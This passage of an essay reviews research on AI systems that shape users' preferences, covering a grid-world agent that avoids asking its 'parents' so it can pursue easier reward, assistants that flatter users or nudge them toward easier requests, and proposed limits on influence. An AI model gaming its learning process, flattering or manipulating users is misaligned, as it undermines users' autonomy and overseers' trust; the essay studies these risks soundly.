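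Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid containing two parents, some money and a stethoscope, where each move subtracts 0.1 points. In one version, both parents would answer "doctor" if asked which career the agent should pursue, and the ordinary agent knows this. Asking would commit it to a goal under which the stethoscope is worth 1 point and the money nothing. It therefore never asks, stays evenly split between the two careers, and takes the money, which it values at ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. Under the goal its parents would have given it, this scores −0.1. The agent with the uninfluenceable learning process fetches the stethoscope and scores 0.9.

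This proposal sacrifices flexibility. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". That is a serious drawback for an assistant whose user may have second thoughts. The assistant would have to serve the wants Alice would have had if nobody had switched it on. It could not gain from soothing her, but it would also have to disregard anything she had come to value through honest conversations with it.

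The methods in this and the last two sections all rely on predicting how a person would develop under different conditions. Such predictions will get harder if most people grow up using AI assistants, because few people will be left who can show what life without one is like.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, so a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant instead of maximising its user's preferences. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants and leaves hard choices to the user. It puts the user's values ahead of passing requests when the two conflict, and lets those values develop without manipulating them. It also refuses to help harm others. They think developers already do something like this, since the people who rate chatbot answers usually judge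 whether an answer is helpful or harmless, not whether they would personally enjoy it.

A role can distinguish cases that a formula scores identically, such as Bob's and Diana's. Encouraging exercise is part of a personal trainer's job, but converting people to conspiracy theories is not part of a news service's. The ideal is less helpful for a general assistant, whose role includes almost everything. If Alice has stopped valuing her health, an assistant that respects her values still needs to know whether that change was legitimate, and the paper leaves that question to accounts such as Ammann's.

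Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate its standards. They think people will agree on rules for a particular role more easily than on a ranking of all outcomes. Where people haven't actually agreed, designers could use the rules that people would accept, or let different groups run their own systems if outsiders would suffer little harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope the parties will at least agree on minimum safety standards for dangerous systems.

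Someone would still have to judge what people would accept, and in practice the developer may often do this. People's standards can also change, since an assistant that shapes its users' ideas about many things may also shape their idea of a good assistant. People who have relied for years on an assistant that flatters them might negotiate for more flattery. Negotiation therefore works best if people can compare assistants and hear from people who don't use any.

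The same paper proposes a technical safeguard for assistants that work on many tasks. A system that adds up its rewards across tasks has an incentive to talk users into requesting easier ones. It would lose that incentive if it ranked outcomes within a given sequence of requests but had no preference between sequences. It would write the best essay it could when asked for one, but would have no preference between being asked for an essay and being asked for a limerick. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is unclear how to build such a system at scale.

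### Governing how people change

Besides requiring inner coherence, reflective endorsement and sound beliefs, Kanwal and Tran want a system to keep people's options open when it is unsure what they want. They also want to limit how far it moves people from a baseline. If *Δ*(*t*) is the distance at time *t* between a person's expected preferences with the system and under the baseline, the limits are

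*Δ*(*t*) ≤ *δ* at every step, and Σ *Δ*(*t*) ≤ *B* in total

The baseline could be minimal intervention or, for an educational system, a human tutor.

Kanwal and Tran intend the first limit to control the speed of change, but as written it controls distance, so a system could move someone the whole permitted distance in one step. The second limit counts a lasting change again at every step. If a tutoring system raised a pupil's love of reading by 1 unit above the baseline and then left her alone, it would use up a budget of 10 after ten steps because her love of reading stayed at that level. Because the formula compares *expected* preferences, a system equally likely to push someone to either political extreme could pass with a distance of zero. Better formulas could fix these faults.

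Kanwal and Tran call the choices of baseline, *δ* and *B* normative and leave them open. They also say that a system may need to intervene to preserve people's agency where existing preferences involve addiction, discrimination or violence. This goes further than a limit, because it lets whoever runs the system decide which preferences need correcting. Farquhar and colleagues, by contrast, call writing down which preferences users should have an "unenviable task", and would rather build systems with no incentive to encourage even the "right" ones.

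One advantage of deliberate steering is that a company can state what changes it aims for and people can hold it to them, whereas nobody told the recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation to polarise anyone. But a system that is good at moving people towards healthy preferences could also move them towards profitable ones, and its owner may sincerely confuse the two. Limits on a system's influence carry much less of this risk than goals for what people should want. The safest goals are those that people choose for themselves, as the nervous traveller did when he asked to lose his fear of flying.
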